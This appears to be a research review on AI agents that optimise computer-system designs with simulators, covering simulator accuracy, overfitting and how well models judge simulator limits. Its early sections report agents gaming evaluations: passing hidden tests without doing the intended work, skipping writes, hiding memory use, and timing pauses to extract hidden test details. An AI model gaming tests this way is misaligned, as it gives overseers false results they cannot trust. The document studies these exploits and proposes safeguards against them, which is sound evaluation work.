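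*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma et al., 2026) tested how well seven combinations of model and coding tool could speed up 12 deliberately slow C programs. Hidden tests checked that each program still worked. After the initial round, some speedups were so large that the researchers examined how the agents had achieved them. They found seven exploits among the 84 results, with recorded speedups of up to 492.8 times. Most of these seven programs produced the expected answers without doing the intended work, or skipped part of what a function was supposed to do.

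Cui and colleagues reran the seven cases with stricter instructions. Six gave valid speedups between 1.0 and 13.1, three of them no higher than 1.2, and the researchers discarded the seventh. The agents wrote new programs for the reruns, so the drop in speedup does not measure exactly how much each exploit had contributed. One expert reviewed only the results that looked suspicious, and a false gain the size of Policy12's would have been far too small to stand out.

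Some of these cases are hard to classify, because a company that runs one workload all day may have good reason to tune its software to that workload. Cui and colleagues propose counting an improvement only if it persists when the inputs are replaced with equivalent ones. This rule excludes saved answers and programs fitted to a particular test. It would not exclude Policy12, which loses writes on every trace, so its improvement would persist even though the simulated machine no longer runs the program correctly.

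### Does it matter whether the agent meant to cheat?

Gupta and colleagues write that ArchAgent was "willing" to take any shortcut, and they put the word in quotation marks themselves. Selection can find an exploit even if the model has no such intention. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 bypasses writes by accident, perhaps because the model left out a condition. The chance that a search with *n* candidates includes at least one of them is

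1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 candidates and over 99% for 5,000. ArchAgent v2 tried more than 12,000. A single accident can be enough, because a design with an apparent gain of 3% or 4% beats every honest candidate and becomes a parent of later ones.

The under-reported memory in libCacheSim looks more like error than deceit. The same model wrote the policies in both experiments, and it under-reported in the simple loop but not when it could explore the simulator's code. In the simple loop it could not see how the simulator used the number, so it may have got the number wrong by mistake. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

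Other cases do involve planning. In HPCAgent-Bench, one agent submitted programs that paused for a time that depended on hidden properties of the input, to try to infer them from the reported speedup. Selection for speed would never have favoured these pauses, because they make a program slower. The attempt gained nothing because the final test used different inputs. In PERFOPT-Bench, agents studied how the test program used their code and then wrote code to suit that test.

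The reported gain is equally wrong whether the model exploits the mistake unknowingly or deliberately, but the cause affects which safeguards work. Independent checks work in both cases. Asking the model to be honest does not help with a mistake it has not detected, and a size function that the model maintains does not prevent it from deliberately hiding memory.

### What each safeguard catches and costs

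| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping assertions on | Policy12 and other violations that developers foresaw | Faults nobody foresaw | Slower simulation |
| Conservation checks | Lost writes, whatever the cause | Undeclared storage | Working out which totals should match |
| Narrow interface | Policy12, false size declarations, changed counters | Faults that permitted functions can still trigger | Some good designs, and developers' time |
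| Independent storage count | Undeclared memory | Everything unrelated to storage | Limits on how agents write code |
| Fresh inputs | Saved answers | Exploits that work on any input | More test runs |
| Plausibility limits | Extreme results | Small false gains | Very little |
| Inspection by hand | Potentially anything | Whatever the reader overlooks | Experts' time |

To avoid slowing down the whole search, a team can run most candidates in the fast build and repeat only the leading ones in a build with assertions. Such a build would have stopped Policy12 at its first bypassed write. C++ also controls standard assertions separately from optimisation, so an optimised build can often keep them.

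A conservation check counts things that should not disappear. ChampSim has no program output to compare with a correct answer, but it can count writes. Let *W* be the number of writes that reach the last-level cache, *M* the number that merge into a block already waiting to be written to memory, *O* the number of blocks sent on to memory, and *D* the increase in the number of changed blocks still in the cache. If nothing has been lost, then

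*W* − *M* = *O* + *D*

apart from the few writes still in transit when the simulation stops. Suppose a million writes arrive, 200,000 merge, 500,000 go to memory and the cache ends with 20,000 more changed blocks than it started with. The left side is 800,000 and the right side is 520,000, so 280,000 writes have vanished. This takes only a few counters, so the evaluator can apply it to every candidate. It would also catch lost writes with causes that the assertion doesn't cover.

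Plausibility limits use even less computing time. Budanaz and colleagues flag any speedup above 2,000 on a processor (16,000 on a GPU), and any program that finishes faster than twice the memory's top speed would allow. Their memory can deliver 5.3 terabytes per second, so a program that is supposed to read a gigabyte but finishes in under 0.09 milliseconds cannot have read it all. These limits and their other automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions for a person to inspect. A submission with a speedup of 5,309 would have been among them. A comparable limit would not have flagged Policy12, because a 3% gain is normal for a new cache policy.

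Researchers can also test the evaluator by submitting a design that ought to fail. Budanaz and colleagues audited tasks from older benchmarks and found 18 in which a program that ignored its input had passed. A team designing a cache could submit a policy that discards every write and check whether the simulator rejects it. This test takes an afternoon at most and can be run before any agent starts searching.

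Inspection by hand can catch the widest range of exploits, but only if people can follow the code. After their search produced policies with thousands of changed lines, Gupta and colleagues discarded candidates that exceeded a limit on lines of code, and they report that this made the designs much easier to understand. They checked designs most closely by hand after a final candidate had emerged, which keeps the work manageable but can let an exploit spread through the search for weeks. Reading the leading candidate whenever the best score jumps can catch an exploit earlier. Because the descendants of an exploiting design may contain the same code, the team has to correct the simulator and score the surviving candidates again, or restart the search from a point before the exploit appeared.

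## When do a simulator's simplifications change which design wins?

Developers leave some details out of a simulator on purpose to keep it fast, so it would be incomplete even if they corrected every mistake. Both mistakes and deliberate omissions make some predictions wrong, but a wrong prediction can still lead to the right choice. For example, if a simulator makes two cache policies each look 20% faster than they are, it still ranks the better one first.

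Simulators of language-model serving, which predict how quickly a group of GPUs would answer users' requests, are a good example because their developers document many of the omissions. SIRIS, by Hwang and colleagues, lists several of these omissions. APEX leaves out tokenisation, the step that splits text into the units a model reads. Vidur tracks the total amount of stored text in a batch of requests, but not the length of each request. GenZ ignores the uneven load on the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

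Whether an omission matters depends on which designs are being compared. Tokenisation should take about as long under one scheduler as under another, so leaving it out will rarely change which scheduler wins. But GenZ would be no use for comparing load balancers like the one the Berkeley group evolved, because it does not simulate the imbalance that these balancers correct.

### When errors cancel

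Suppose a simulator predicts response times *P_A* and *P_B* for two designs and leaves out costs *c_A* and *c_B*. The true difference between them is

true B − true A = (*P_B* − *P_A*) + (*c_B* − *c_A*)

If the simulator's omissions would add the same amount to both designs, the second bracket is zero and the simulated difference is exactly right. If A leads in the simulator, B is actually better when *c_A* exceeds *c_B* by more than A's predicted lead. The times in this invented example are in milliseconds.

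| Design | Predicted | True time if both omit 10 | True time if A omits 15 and B omits 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 105 |
| B | 95 | 105 | 100 |
| Faster design | A | A | B |

The average error does not show whether A or B is the better design. The predictions are 10 milliseconds too low on average in both cases. As a percentage of the true times, the average error is 9.8% when A wins and 9.6% when B wins, so the simulator looks slightly more accurate when B wins, even though it then picks the wrong design.

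If a simulator omits the same amount of time from both designs, the winner stays the same but the percentage gain changes. In the first case, the simulator predicts that B takes 5.6% longer than A, but the true figure is 5%. The percentage stays the same only if both predictions are wrong by the same factor.

A simulator's errors tend to differ between designs that use different parts of the system. Asri, Pedram and colleagues warn about this in *Simulator Calibration for Accelerator-Rich Architecture Studies*, which concerns research on accelerators, specialised chips that take over some of a processor's work. Suppose a task takes 100 milliseconds on the processor and 25 on the accelerator, a fourfold speedup. A simulator that models the accelerator perfectly but overestimates the processor's time by 50% will give a sixfold speedup.

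Estimates reversed the real ranking of two algorithms in the database study by Cheng and colleagues. Database indexes speed up searches but take up storage, so an algorithm has to choose which ones to build. On a standard benchmark, PostgreSQL's cost estimator predicted that the indexes chosen by an algorithm called DB2Advis would reduce the cost of the queries by 49.7%, compared with 42.6% for those chosen by a rival, Extend. When the researchers ran the queries, they were 7.8% slower with DB2Advis's indexes than with Extend's. One reason was that the estimator treated every access as a disk read, even when the data was already in memory.

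The researchers' search first optimised estimated cost, which produced policies whose gains disappeared in practice. They then switched to measured running time. On a second benchmark, the resulting algorithm beat Extend by 6.3%, although its estimated cost reduction was about nine percentage points smaller.

An automated search is more likely than a person to run into simulator errors that affect some designs more than others, because it tries many more designs. If a simulator ignores network congestion, designs that send a lot of data look better than they are. Hwang and colleagues expect that a search may favour such designs, but they have not yet tested this.

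### An old warning about simulators

Computer architects raised this problem long before automated research systems existed. Gibson, Kunz and colleagues compared several simulators with Stanford's FLASH multiprocessor and warned that architects often assume "without proof" that an inaccurate simulator will still predict trends correctly.

*Architectural Simulators Considered Harmful* (Nowatzki, Menon and colleagues, 2015) criticized the field's reliance on simulators more broadly. It listed eight common pitfalls and warned that relative trends may not hold if the simulator's errors interact with the technique under test. An earlier workshop version named gem5, a widely used processor simulator, and three other tools in its title. The introduction to that version, as quoted in xieby1's reading notes (2020), argued that belief in detailed simulators "is hurting the field" and had created an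 implicit standard for how researchers must evaluate ideas.

Some simulator developers shared part of this concern. In *gem5 Horrors and what we can do about it*, Lowe-Power (2015) wrote that gem5's growth had "not been without pain" and described four problems. The post came out in June, months before the journal article.

Zhang, Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Validating Simplified Processor Models in Architectural Studies*, proposed judging a simplified simulator by whether it ranks designs correctly. Their reference was a detailed four-core model with a ten-stage pipeline. They replaced its cores with a very simple version that completes one instruction per cycle unless it is waiting for the cache, and kept the memory system unchanged. They then compared LRU with two newer cache policies on 15 combinations of programs.

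The simple core models mostly ranked designs in the same order as the detailed ones. The researchers report that most of the mismatches were either no larger than the experimental noise or occurred where even the detailed model showed no clear winner. They also note that validating the simple model still required a detailed one.

This worked partly because the simplified component was not the one under test. The same simple core would be useless for comparing pipeline designs, because it would model them all identically. The detailed cores were also fairly simple and did not access data for instructions that follow a wrongly predicted branch. In more complex processors, such accesses can fill the cache with useless data or fetch useful data early. ChampSim also leaves them out. Policy31 is more selective about new data than Mockingjay, so the omission could affect the two policies unequally,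 and even a small difference would matter for a lead of 0.9%.

### Can language models tell when a limitation matters?

SIRIS tests whether a language model can judge when to trust a simulator's ranking. Hwang and colleagues used a version of the serving simulator LLMServingSim as the reference simulator, treating its results as correct. They then made altered copies of it, each with one modelling limitation.

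The problems cover three decisions in a serving system. Routing determines which copy of the model handles a request, which matters because a copy that has already processed the same opening text can reuse that work. Handoff determines whether the GPU that processed a prompt also generates the answer or sends the stored state to another GPU. Local scheduling determines how much of a long prompt to process at once.

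| Decision | Injected limitation | Pairs of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Counts reused text only up to 512 tokens | 6 |
| Routing | Counts reused text only in blocks of 256 tokens | 6 |
| Handoff | Gives each pair of GPUs its own network link | 6 |
| Local scheduling | Skips part of the interpolation between measured costs | 5 |
| Local scheduling | Bases a step's cost on its largest request instead of the sum | 2 |
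| Local scheduling | Swaps the two coordinates when looking up a cost | 2 |
| Local scheduling | Uses a wrong interpolation formula | 2 |

The task in each problem is to identify which of four designs is fastest on a given workload. The two problems in a pair have the same designs and the same limitation, and differ only in the workload. The altered simulator ranks the same design first in both. The reference simulator also ranks that design first on one workload, which upholds the recommendation, but ranks a different design first on the other, which overturns it. The limitation changes the predictions in both problems, so noticing it is not enough to solve the pair.

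In one of the handoff pairs, for example, the real specification has all transfers leaving a GPU share one network connection, so they may have to queue, but in the altered simulator they never do. The table compares a design that spreads requests over other GPUs with one that never moves them. The figures are the times, in seconds, within which 95% of requests finish.

| Workload | Spreading, altered simulator | Spreading, reference | Never moving, both simulators |
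|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transfers | 2.826 | 3.030 | 3.465 |
| Larger transfers | 1.649 | 2.056 | 1.816 |

With smaller transfers, the delay the simulator omits is about 0.20 seconds, well below spreading's predicted lead of 0.64. With larger transfers, the delay rises to 0.41 seconds, more than the predicted lead of 0.17, so never moving requests is the better choice.

The models could read the simulator's code, settings, predictions and execution records, but could not run anything. They made a first choice, then received a request to review it and name any limitation that mattered. Hwang and colleagues scored them with two formulas:

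*J* = (*U* + *O*) / 2

*D* = (*U* − *O*) / 2

*U* is the percentage of upheld problems the model solved, and *O* is the percentage of overturned ones. *J*, which the paper calls judgment, is the average of the two. *D*, or disposition, is positive if the model did better on upheld problems, usually because it accepted the simulator's choice too often. A model that always accepts the simulator's choice has *U* = 100 and *O* = 0, so its *J* is 50 and its *D* is +50.

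Thirteen models attempted the 29 pairs three times each, for 87 attempts per model. These are their results after the review.

| Model | *U* (%) | *O* (%) | *J* | *D* | Both halves solved, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 | 30 |
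| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 | 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95 | 30 | 63 | +33 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 23 | 60 | +37 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 18 | 59 | +40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 | 22 | 52 | +30 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 6 | 51 | +45 | 5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 | 0 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved both halves in most of their attempts. Most of the others usually accepted the simulator's choice, and the weakest accepted it almost every time. In a control condition that provided the reference simulator's code and results, every model had a *J* of at least 90, so they could all read a correct simulator. In a second control with no simulator, *J* was between 20 and 37, and random guessing among four designs would give 25. This agrees with ArchEval, where agents without a simulator were also poor judges of designs.

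### Finding the limitation is only half the job

By the paper's count, 319 of the 1,238 responses that correctly named the limitation, about a quarter, still chose the wrong design. In 190 of them the model kept a choice it should have rejected, in 102 it abandoned a correct choice, and in 27 it rejected a wrong design but picked another wrong one. For the eight models with loss measurements, abandoning a correct choice raised response times by a median of 14%, and keeping a wrong one raised them by 24%.

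Several of the published conversations suggest that a good answer requires estimating how much a simplification affects the result. In the handoff problem with smaller transfers, GPT-6.1 Sol noticed that the simulator omitted a network queue and estimated that the queue would raise the time for spreading requests to about 3.03 seconds, which matches the reference. That was still faster than never moving them, so it kept the simulator's choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same limitation but called the congestion "severe" without calculating it, and wrongly switched designs. With the larger transfers, it calculated the congestion and was right to switch.

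Telling models to look for limitations had mixed effects. Hwang and colleagues told three models to read the simulator's code before answering and check it against the description of the real system. GPT-5.6 Sol then named the limitation in 166 of its 174 responses, up from 112. It solved more of the 87 overturned problems (59, up from 34) but fewer of the upheld ones (60, down from 76). GPT-5.6 Luna also found more limitations, but its total correct answers fell from 102 to 99. GPT-6.1 Sol, which already read the code without the instruction, changed little. The instruction may have made the models suspicious, because it hinted that the code and the description might disagree.

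The review turn helped more, correcting 179 choices across the thirteen models, but it also made 50 correct choices wrong. Most of the corrections were on overturned problems, and 46 of the 50 new errors were on upheld ones. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the review also gave models another chance to read files, and the study did not compare it with simply letting them work for longer.

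Asking more specifically about the unequal costs in the algebra above may work better. In two small side experiments, Hwang and colleagues asked the models whether the limitation affected all the designs equally and whether it was enough to overturn the leader's advantage. The models solved both halves of a pair in 37 of 60 attempts in each experiment, compared with 31 and 30 under the ordinary review.

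Showing a reviewing model the simulator's output can also make its judgment worse. GPT-6.1 Sol had a *J* of 89 when given only the altered simulator's code, settings and cost data, and 79 when also given the predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol's *J* fell from 59 to 47 when it was given the execution records as well as the code, though it reached 63 when given all the material. This is weak evidence because only two models were tested, but it would be easy to ask a reviewing model to assess the code before showing it the scores.

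### When should a model overrule the simulator?

Half the problems in SIRIS are overturned by design. The proportion in real projects is unknown, and it affects whether letting a model overrule the simulator is a good idea. If the simulator's first choice is correct in a fraction *p* of cases, always accepting it gives an accuracy of *p*. With *U* and *O* written as fractions, a reviewing model's accuracy is

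*pU* + (1 − *p*)*O*

Based on the SIRIS figures, GPT-6 Astra improves on the simulator only if the simulator picks the right design less than about 92% of the time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the limit is about 82%. If a simulator with known limitations still picked the right design 95% of the time, letting GPT-6 Astra overrule it would reduce accuracy to about 92%. In that case, a model's objection is a good reason to run another test, but not to switch designs.

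These thresholds depend on the results carrying over to other problems, and SIRIS covers only one domain, with seven injected limitations. Two of them, the swapped coordinates and the wrong formula, are coding errors rather than simplifications. Hwang and colleagues also removed problems that could not be settled from the available files, so real cases may be harder. Most importantly, the correct answers come from the reference simulator, which has limitations of its own, so a model could lose points for choosing the design that would win on real GPUs. The paper includes one small comparison on real hardware, but no case of a model improving real performance by overruling the simulator.

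### When agents change the simulator

If a missing detail matters, researchers can add it to the simulator. Language models now do some of this work, and researchers then have to decide what to check the new simulator against.

The first version of Cheng and colleagues' PostgreSQL cache simulator left out table scans, so they set up an outer loop in which a language model revised the simulator over five generations. For each version, an inner search spent 50 rounds looking for a good cache policy. The program then built the best policy into the real database, measured it, and used the result to guide the next revision.

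The model made better simulators when it had several existing policies to work from instead of only PostgreSQL's default. The policies' code showed what information a real policy can obtain, and their measured performance gave the simulator more results to match. The measurements also revealed a problem with the score. The early simulators counted how often the cache held the requested data, which treats all evictions as equal. But the database must write a changed page to disk before evicting it, which takes around 200 microseconds, compared with around 20 for a sequential read. The score therefore left out more delay for policies that often evicted changed pages. After the model added these delays to the score, the search found a policy that prioritizes evicting unchanged pages.

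PostgreSQL was the independent reference here, because a revised simulator could succeed only if its best policy ran well in the real database. This is a good test of whether a simulator leads to good designs, but a weaker test of its predictions, because an inaccurate simulator can still happen to lead the search to a good policy. The database measurements also helped to choose between versions, so the winner's curse may slightly inflate the best measurement.

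*Simthesizer* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to add features to a simulator of language-model serving. The agent turns a plain-language request into a detailed specification, identifies which parts of the simulator to change, and writes the code. If measurements from a real system are available, it compares the simulator with them and revises its work.

In one case, the agent had to add speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. To check *K* drafted tokens, the large model normally processes *K* + 1 positions. The agent's code used *K* + 1 positions for the final layer but only *K* for the others. The code ran, but the simulated system handled 13.4% more work per second than the real one. Comparison with real measurements exposed the error, and the corrected version was 4.7% too low overall.

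A mistake like this could easily change which design wins. It would not benefit a system without speculative decoding. Among systems that use speculative decoding, the missing position is half of the work when the draft length *K* is 1 but only a ninth when *K* is 8, so the faulty simulator would probably favour short drafts. A search for the best draft length could therefore choose the wrong one.

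Kim and colleagues tested the method on three new features. When the agent extended their own software, the resulting simulators had an average throughput error of 2.51% against a real two-GPU system, compared with 6.03% when it extended two existing simulators. The agent's rules and checks also seem to have reduced the error, which for speculative decoding was 2.84% with them and 4.70% without.

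Real measurements play the same role here as PostgreSQL does in the database study, but they are not always available, and researchers need simulators most when there is no real system to measure. For unreleased hardware or a new technique, the agent relies on published results and existing code instead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that the simulator agrees with the target system.

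The check is also weaker if the agent has already used the measurements to make corrections. The 4.7% error comes from the same recorded workload that exposed the mistake, so the error on a new workload could be larger. As with designs, researchers need to withhold some measurements from the agent. Hwang and colleagues recommend keeping a reference that is independent of a changing simulator. Otherwise, an agent that can edit both the design and the simulator could raise its score by changing either one. Scores from different simulator versions are not comparable, so researchers need to rerun the baseline each time the simulator changes.

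### Ranking or average error?

Researchers usually validate a simulator by reporting its average prediction error, as Kim and colleagues do. The error roughly indicates how large a gain must be before the ranking is reliable. If each prediction can be wrong by up to 2.5% in either direction, two designs might need to differ by about 5% before their order is certain. A thirteenfold speedup would easily exceed that, but most gains from cache policies would not.

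That rule is often too strict because designs share many of their errors, which cancel when the designs are compared. It can also be too lenient because the worst errors are larger than the average. In Simthesizer's tests without added features, predicted throughput was off by 0.2% to 4.5%, and the predicted average wait for the first word of an answer by 4% to 22%. A simulator that ranks designs well by throughput may therefore be unreliable for waiting times.

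The error also depends on the programs used to measure it. *Portable Targeted Sampling Framework Using LLVM* (2025) describes tuning gem5 on microbenchmarks, small programs that each test one part of a processor. The error fell below 5% on many of them but still exceeded 600% on real scientific applications. This was partly because gem5 split certain paired memory instructions into two operations, while the real processor apparently handled each pair as one.

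A simulator can also have large errors and still rank most pairs correctly. *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* (2024) compared gem5 with a real Intel processor and found an average error of 87%, but gem5 ranked about 84% of pairs of programs correctly by speed. That comparison used different programs on one processor, so it doesn't show how well gem5 would rank different processors running the same program. Programs can differ in speed many times over, which makes them easier to rank than two cache policies that differ by 1%.

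To test a ranking of designs, researchers have to build several of them in the reference system. Zhang and colleagues could do this because their reference was a simulator they could modify. Earlier studies that used a real processor as the reference could only measure how well a simulator predicted that one machine. Rankings are easier to test for software, because researchers can install two cache policies in the same database and compare them.

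Zhang and colleagues also suggest comparing improvement ratios, which preserve more information than a ranking. In the example at the start, the simulator predicts that B takes 1.06 times as long as A. The true ratio is 1.05 if the omitted costs are equal and 0.95 if they are not. The average error was almost the same in both cases, but the predicted ratio is close to the true one only in the first. Comparing the ratios also shows how far a reported percentage is from the true gain.

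For a search choosing between designs, how accurately the simulator predicts their ranking and the ratios between their results is usually a better test than its average error. Average error matters more when the prediction itself is the result, such as how many GPUs a company needs to buy or whether a service will meet a time limit. It also matters when one side of the comparison comes from outside the simulator, because that side doesn't share the simulator's errors and so can't cancel them.

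A simulator can pass a ranking test by chance if the test has only a few designs, and can pass easily if the designs are far apart in performance. If two designs differ by less than the noise in the reference, a disagreement about their order is not evidence against the simulator. The test designs also need to differ from each other in the same ways the candidates do. A simulator that ignores network queues may rank a dozen designs correctly if they all send about the same amount of data, then misrank a candidate that sends twice as much. One remedy is to take the test designs from the search itself, including some with similar scores but very different memory or network use.

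## Do the gains hold on new workloads and real machines?

Even when a simulator ranks designs correctly on one set of programs, the ranking can change on another. Mockingjay, ArchAgent's starting point, had beaten LRU by 7% on the SPEC programs. On traces from Google's data centres, Gupta and colleagues found that it ran 9.5% slower than LRU. The Google simulations used four cores instead of one, but Mockingjay also beats LRU on four-core SPEC runs, so the difference in programs is the more likely cause.

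### New policies for Google's programs

Gupta and colleagues simulated 11 workloads from a public collection of Google traces on a processor whose four cores all run threads of the same workload and share one last-level cache. Two ArchAgent searches each produced a new policy. The table compares the new policies' gains over LRU with those of SHiP, an older design that was the best existing policy on these traces.

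| Policy | Without prefetching | With prefetching |
|---|---|---|
| SHiP | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Policy61 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Policy62 | 6.1% | 8.2% |

Mockingjay bases its predictions on which instruction fetched a block. This works badly when one instruction serves several purposes. A large program may call the same copying routine for small tables it will soon reuse and for long streams of data it will never reread, and the prediction averages the two. Policy61, which took four days to evolve, keeps Mockingjay's method but also records the path by which the program reached the instruction. Policy62, which took two days, replaces Mockingjay's method with something close to SHiP. SHiP learns whether its prediction was right only when the cache evicts a block, while Policy62 learns at every access and so adapts faster.

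These explanations are the researchers' interpretation, but the drop in Mockingjay's performance is well supported. In a separate study of 213 traces, Kypriotis and colleagues also found that Mockingjay does badly on Google's programs.

The paper's abstract gives the gain over the best earlier policy as 5.3%. That is the difference in percentage points between Policy62's 8.2% speedup over LRU and SHiP's 2.9%. Dividing the two speeds (1.082 / 1.029 ≈ 1.052) shows that Policy62 is 5.2% faster than SHiP. The distinction hardly matters here, but it grows with the size of the gains. If two designs beat a baseline by 50% and 80%, they are 30 points apart, but the second is only 20% faster than the first. The choice of SHiP for the comparison matters much more, since Policy62 is almost 20% faster than Mockingjay, the starting code.

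The search and the final test used the same 11 workloads at different lengths. Policy61's search ran 50 million instructions per workload and Policy62's ran 20 million, while the final test ran 75 million. If all these runs began at the same point, the search had already used two-thirds of Policy61's test and about a quarter of Policy62's. The winner's curse has probably inflated both gains a little, though the same inflation would matter less to a gain of 5% than to one of 0.9%. The results show that ArchAgent can quickly find a good policy for these 11 workloads, but they don't show how well Policy62 would do on another Google program.

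### A 0.3% lead on held-out workloads

In August 2026, Gonzalez and colleagues tested ArchAgent v2 more strictly by using it to design prefetchers under the rules of the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, held earlier that year. The organisers gave contestants one set of workloads for development and ranked the entries on another.

The contest covers all three cache levels. A change to the prefetcher at one level can cancel a gain at another, and the original ArchAgent made little progress when it evolved all three together. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore evolved the first-level prefetcher alone, froze the best version, and then did the same for the second-level and last-level prefetchers. Two further searches adjusted all three at once, the first using single-core simulations and the second using both single-core and four-core simulations. The process took up to two months.

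The search for the first-level prefetcher alone tried more than 12,000 candidates, and about half failed to compile, ran slowly or led to no improvement. The best score kept rising while the typical candidate stayed near the baseline, so progress came from finding rare good designs. The largest single step in the winning design's ancestry was a 4% gain over the parent design, and it came between days 20 and 30, when the search combined ideas from populations that had evolved separately.

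For the final test, Gonzalez and colleagues ran longer simulations that included programs the search had not used and, for four cores, new combinations of traces. Overall, the evolved design was 3.8% faster than the contest's baseline and 0.3% faster than BertiGO, the human-designed winner. On a single core with limited memory bandwidth, it beat the baseline by 4.6%, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO, but on four cores it was about 1.5% slower than BertiGO.

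The loss on four cores also shows how a faster substitute can mislead a search. Four-core simulations are slow, so one of the later searches used only single-core runs and counted the low-bandwidth setting twice. A single core with little bandwidth was supposed to resemble a core that shares its bandwidth with three others. The final design did best in the low-bandwidth single-core setting and worst on four cores. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the weak four-core result to introducing four-core simulations only in the last stage.

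The overall winner therefore depends on how much each setting counts. If the contest's three settings count equally, the reported figures imply a lead of about 0.4% on a single core with ample bandwidth. Counting the four-core setting twice would then turn the 0.3% overall lead into a deficit of about 0.15%. A buyer of four-core processors would have good reason to prefer BertiGO.

ArchAgent's gains of 5.3% on Google's traces and 0.3% here are over different baselines, so the drop between them does not measure overfitting. SHiP's designers had not tuned it for Google's programs, whereas BertiGO's designers had worked on this contest. The 0.3% is still a better measure of how ArchAgent compares with experts, because both sides had the same development workloads and were evaluated on the same test.

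### Does more varied testing prevent overfitting?

To avoid overfitting, the Berkeley group advises searching on varied workloads, keeping a separate validation set and penalising long programs. Cheng and colleagues write that when they searched for a spot-instance policy using only one pattern of availability, the resulting policy did worse on unseen workloads, and that more diverse traces reduced the problem.

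The appendix they cite for this describes a different comparison. They set aside 70% of the traces for testing, then ran one search on all the remaining traces and another on 3% of them. The evolved policies' savings followed similar curves in both cases, and their ranking against two existing policies stayed the same. This result and the damage reported in the main text could both be true, because a small sample can still contain several patterns of availability, and variety may matter more than quantity. But the appendix does not demonstrate that damage, so the advice rests more on general reasoning than on this experiment.

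The amount of feedback may matter too. On the same task, Cheng and colleagues varied how much they told the model about each candidate. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the model saw only the total cost, by 13.0% when it saw details of the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when it saw a full breakdown for every trace. They conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting, presumably because the model starts writing rules for individual traces.

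The evidence for that last step is thin, because a difference of 2.8 points between two kinds of feedback could easily be noise. In the main comparison, the standard deviation between repeated searches on this task ranged from 0.5 to 5 on a cost of about 100, depending on the framework and the model. The larger difference between feedback on total cost and feedback on the five worst scenarios is more convincing, and suggests that a search benefits from knowing where a design fails.

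On a task that involved repairing faulty network measurements, the group also found that a 174-line program generalised better to noisy data than an 868-line one. A short program has less room for special cases, but one pair of programs is not enough to show that shorter programs generalise better as a rule.

### Losses that a good average hides

Even with a large and varied test set, reporting only the average can hide large losses on a few workloads. A design that gains 10% on 95 workloads and loses 40% on another five has an average gain of 7.5%. If those five workloads belong to an important customer, a company may be better off keeping its old design.

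One way to reduce such losses is to show the model where a design fails and why. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) built a system called Robusta to do this. They tested it on traffic engineering, which assigns data flows to paths through a large network. They started with a heuristic (a fast rule that gives good but not always optimal answers) used by Microsoft. The heuristic sends every small flow along its shortest path and then computes the best routes for the large ones.

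Robusta first uses an analysis tool to find traffic patterns for which the heuristic falls furthest short of the optimum. A second tool groups these patterns into regions with a common cause. In one region, many small flows fill the links that a few large flows need. The language model turns the analysis into suggestions, and a search writes a separate heuristic for each region. The heuristic for the region described above places the large flows first.

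Karimi and colleagues compared Robusta with FunSearch, an earlier search program from Google DeepMind that had no such analysis, on a 20-node network with 1,500 held-out traffic patterns. They measured how far each design fell short of the optimum. FunSearch's largest shortfall was 14% of the original heuristic's, and Robusta's was 0.5%. Robusta's designs also had a smaller average shortfall and took no longer to run than the original.

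The analysis tools could not examine code written by a language model, so the held-out patterns were ones that the original heuristic handled badly. The new heuristics may have undetected weaknesses on other patterns. The improvement was also smaller on a network of 196 nodes, where the original heuristic's worst shortfall was 46%. A heuristic that Robusta had evolved on a smaller network reduced this to 27%, which removed about two-fifths of the shortfall, compared with nearly all of it on the small network.

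### Optimising for the worst cases

In *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (November 2026), Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, asked whether the problem starts with the score itself. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for admitting requests to a GPU. Requests arrive one at a time, each with a value and a size, and the rule must accept or reject each one without knowing what will come next. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival until the GPU is full. The researchers ran each search five times on two days of traces from Microsoft's Azure cloud and tested the rules on five later days.

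| What the search optimised | Average gain | Streams made worse | Average over the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% loss |
| The same, with deliberately hard streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% loss |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% gain |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% gain |
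| *Human-designed rule, for comparison* | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% gain |

The rules that did best on average rejected low-value requests to save room for better ones. Better requests usually arrived on long streams, but short streams ended while the GPU still had room, and most of the losses occurred on them. The percentages may understate how large these losses were for a short stream, because they are relative to the baseline's value on an average stream, which is probably higher than its value on a short one.

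Adding hard streams to the search did not prevent losses on short streams, because the search still optimised an average and large gains on long streams outweighed those losses. This qualifies the Berkeley group's advice to use diverse workloads, since varied workloads can reveal a loss without lowering the average enough to steer the search away from it.

The team's own method, TAILOR, runs the candidate and the baseline on the same workloads, takes the difference in cost on each, and optimises the average of the largest 5% of those differences. A negative average means that the candidate has a lower cost on average even on the workloads where it compares worst. A percentile is a weaker target because it shows only where the worst 5% begins, so a search can improve it without reducing the losses beyond that point.

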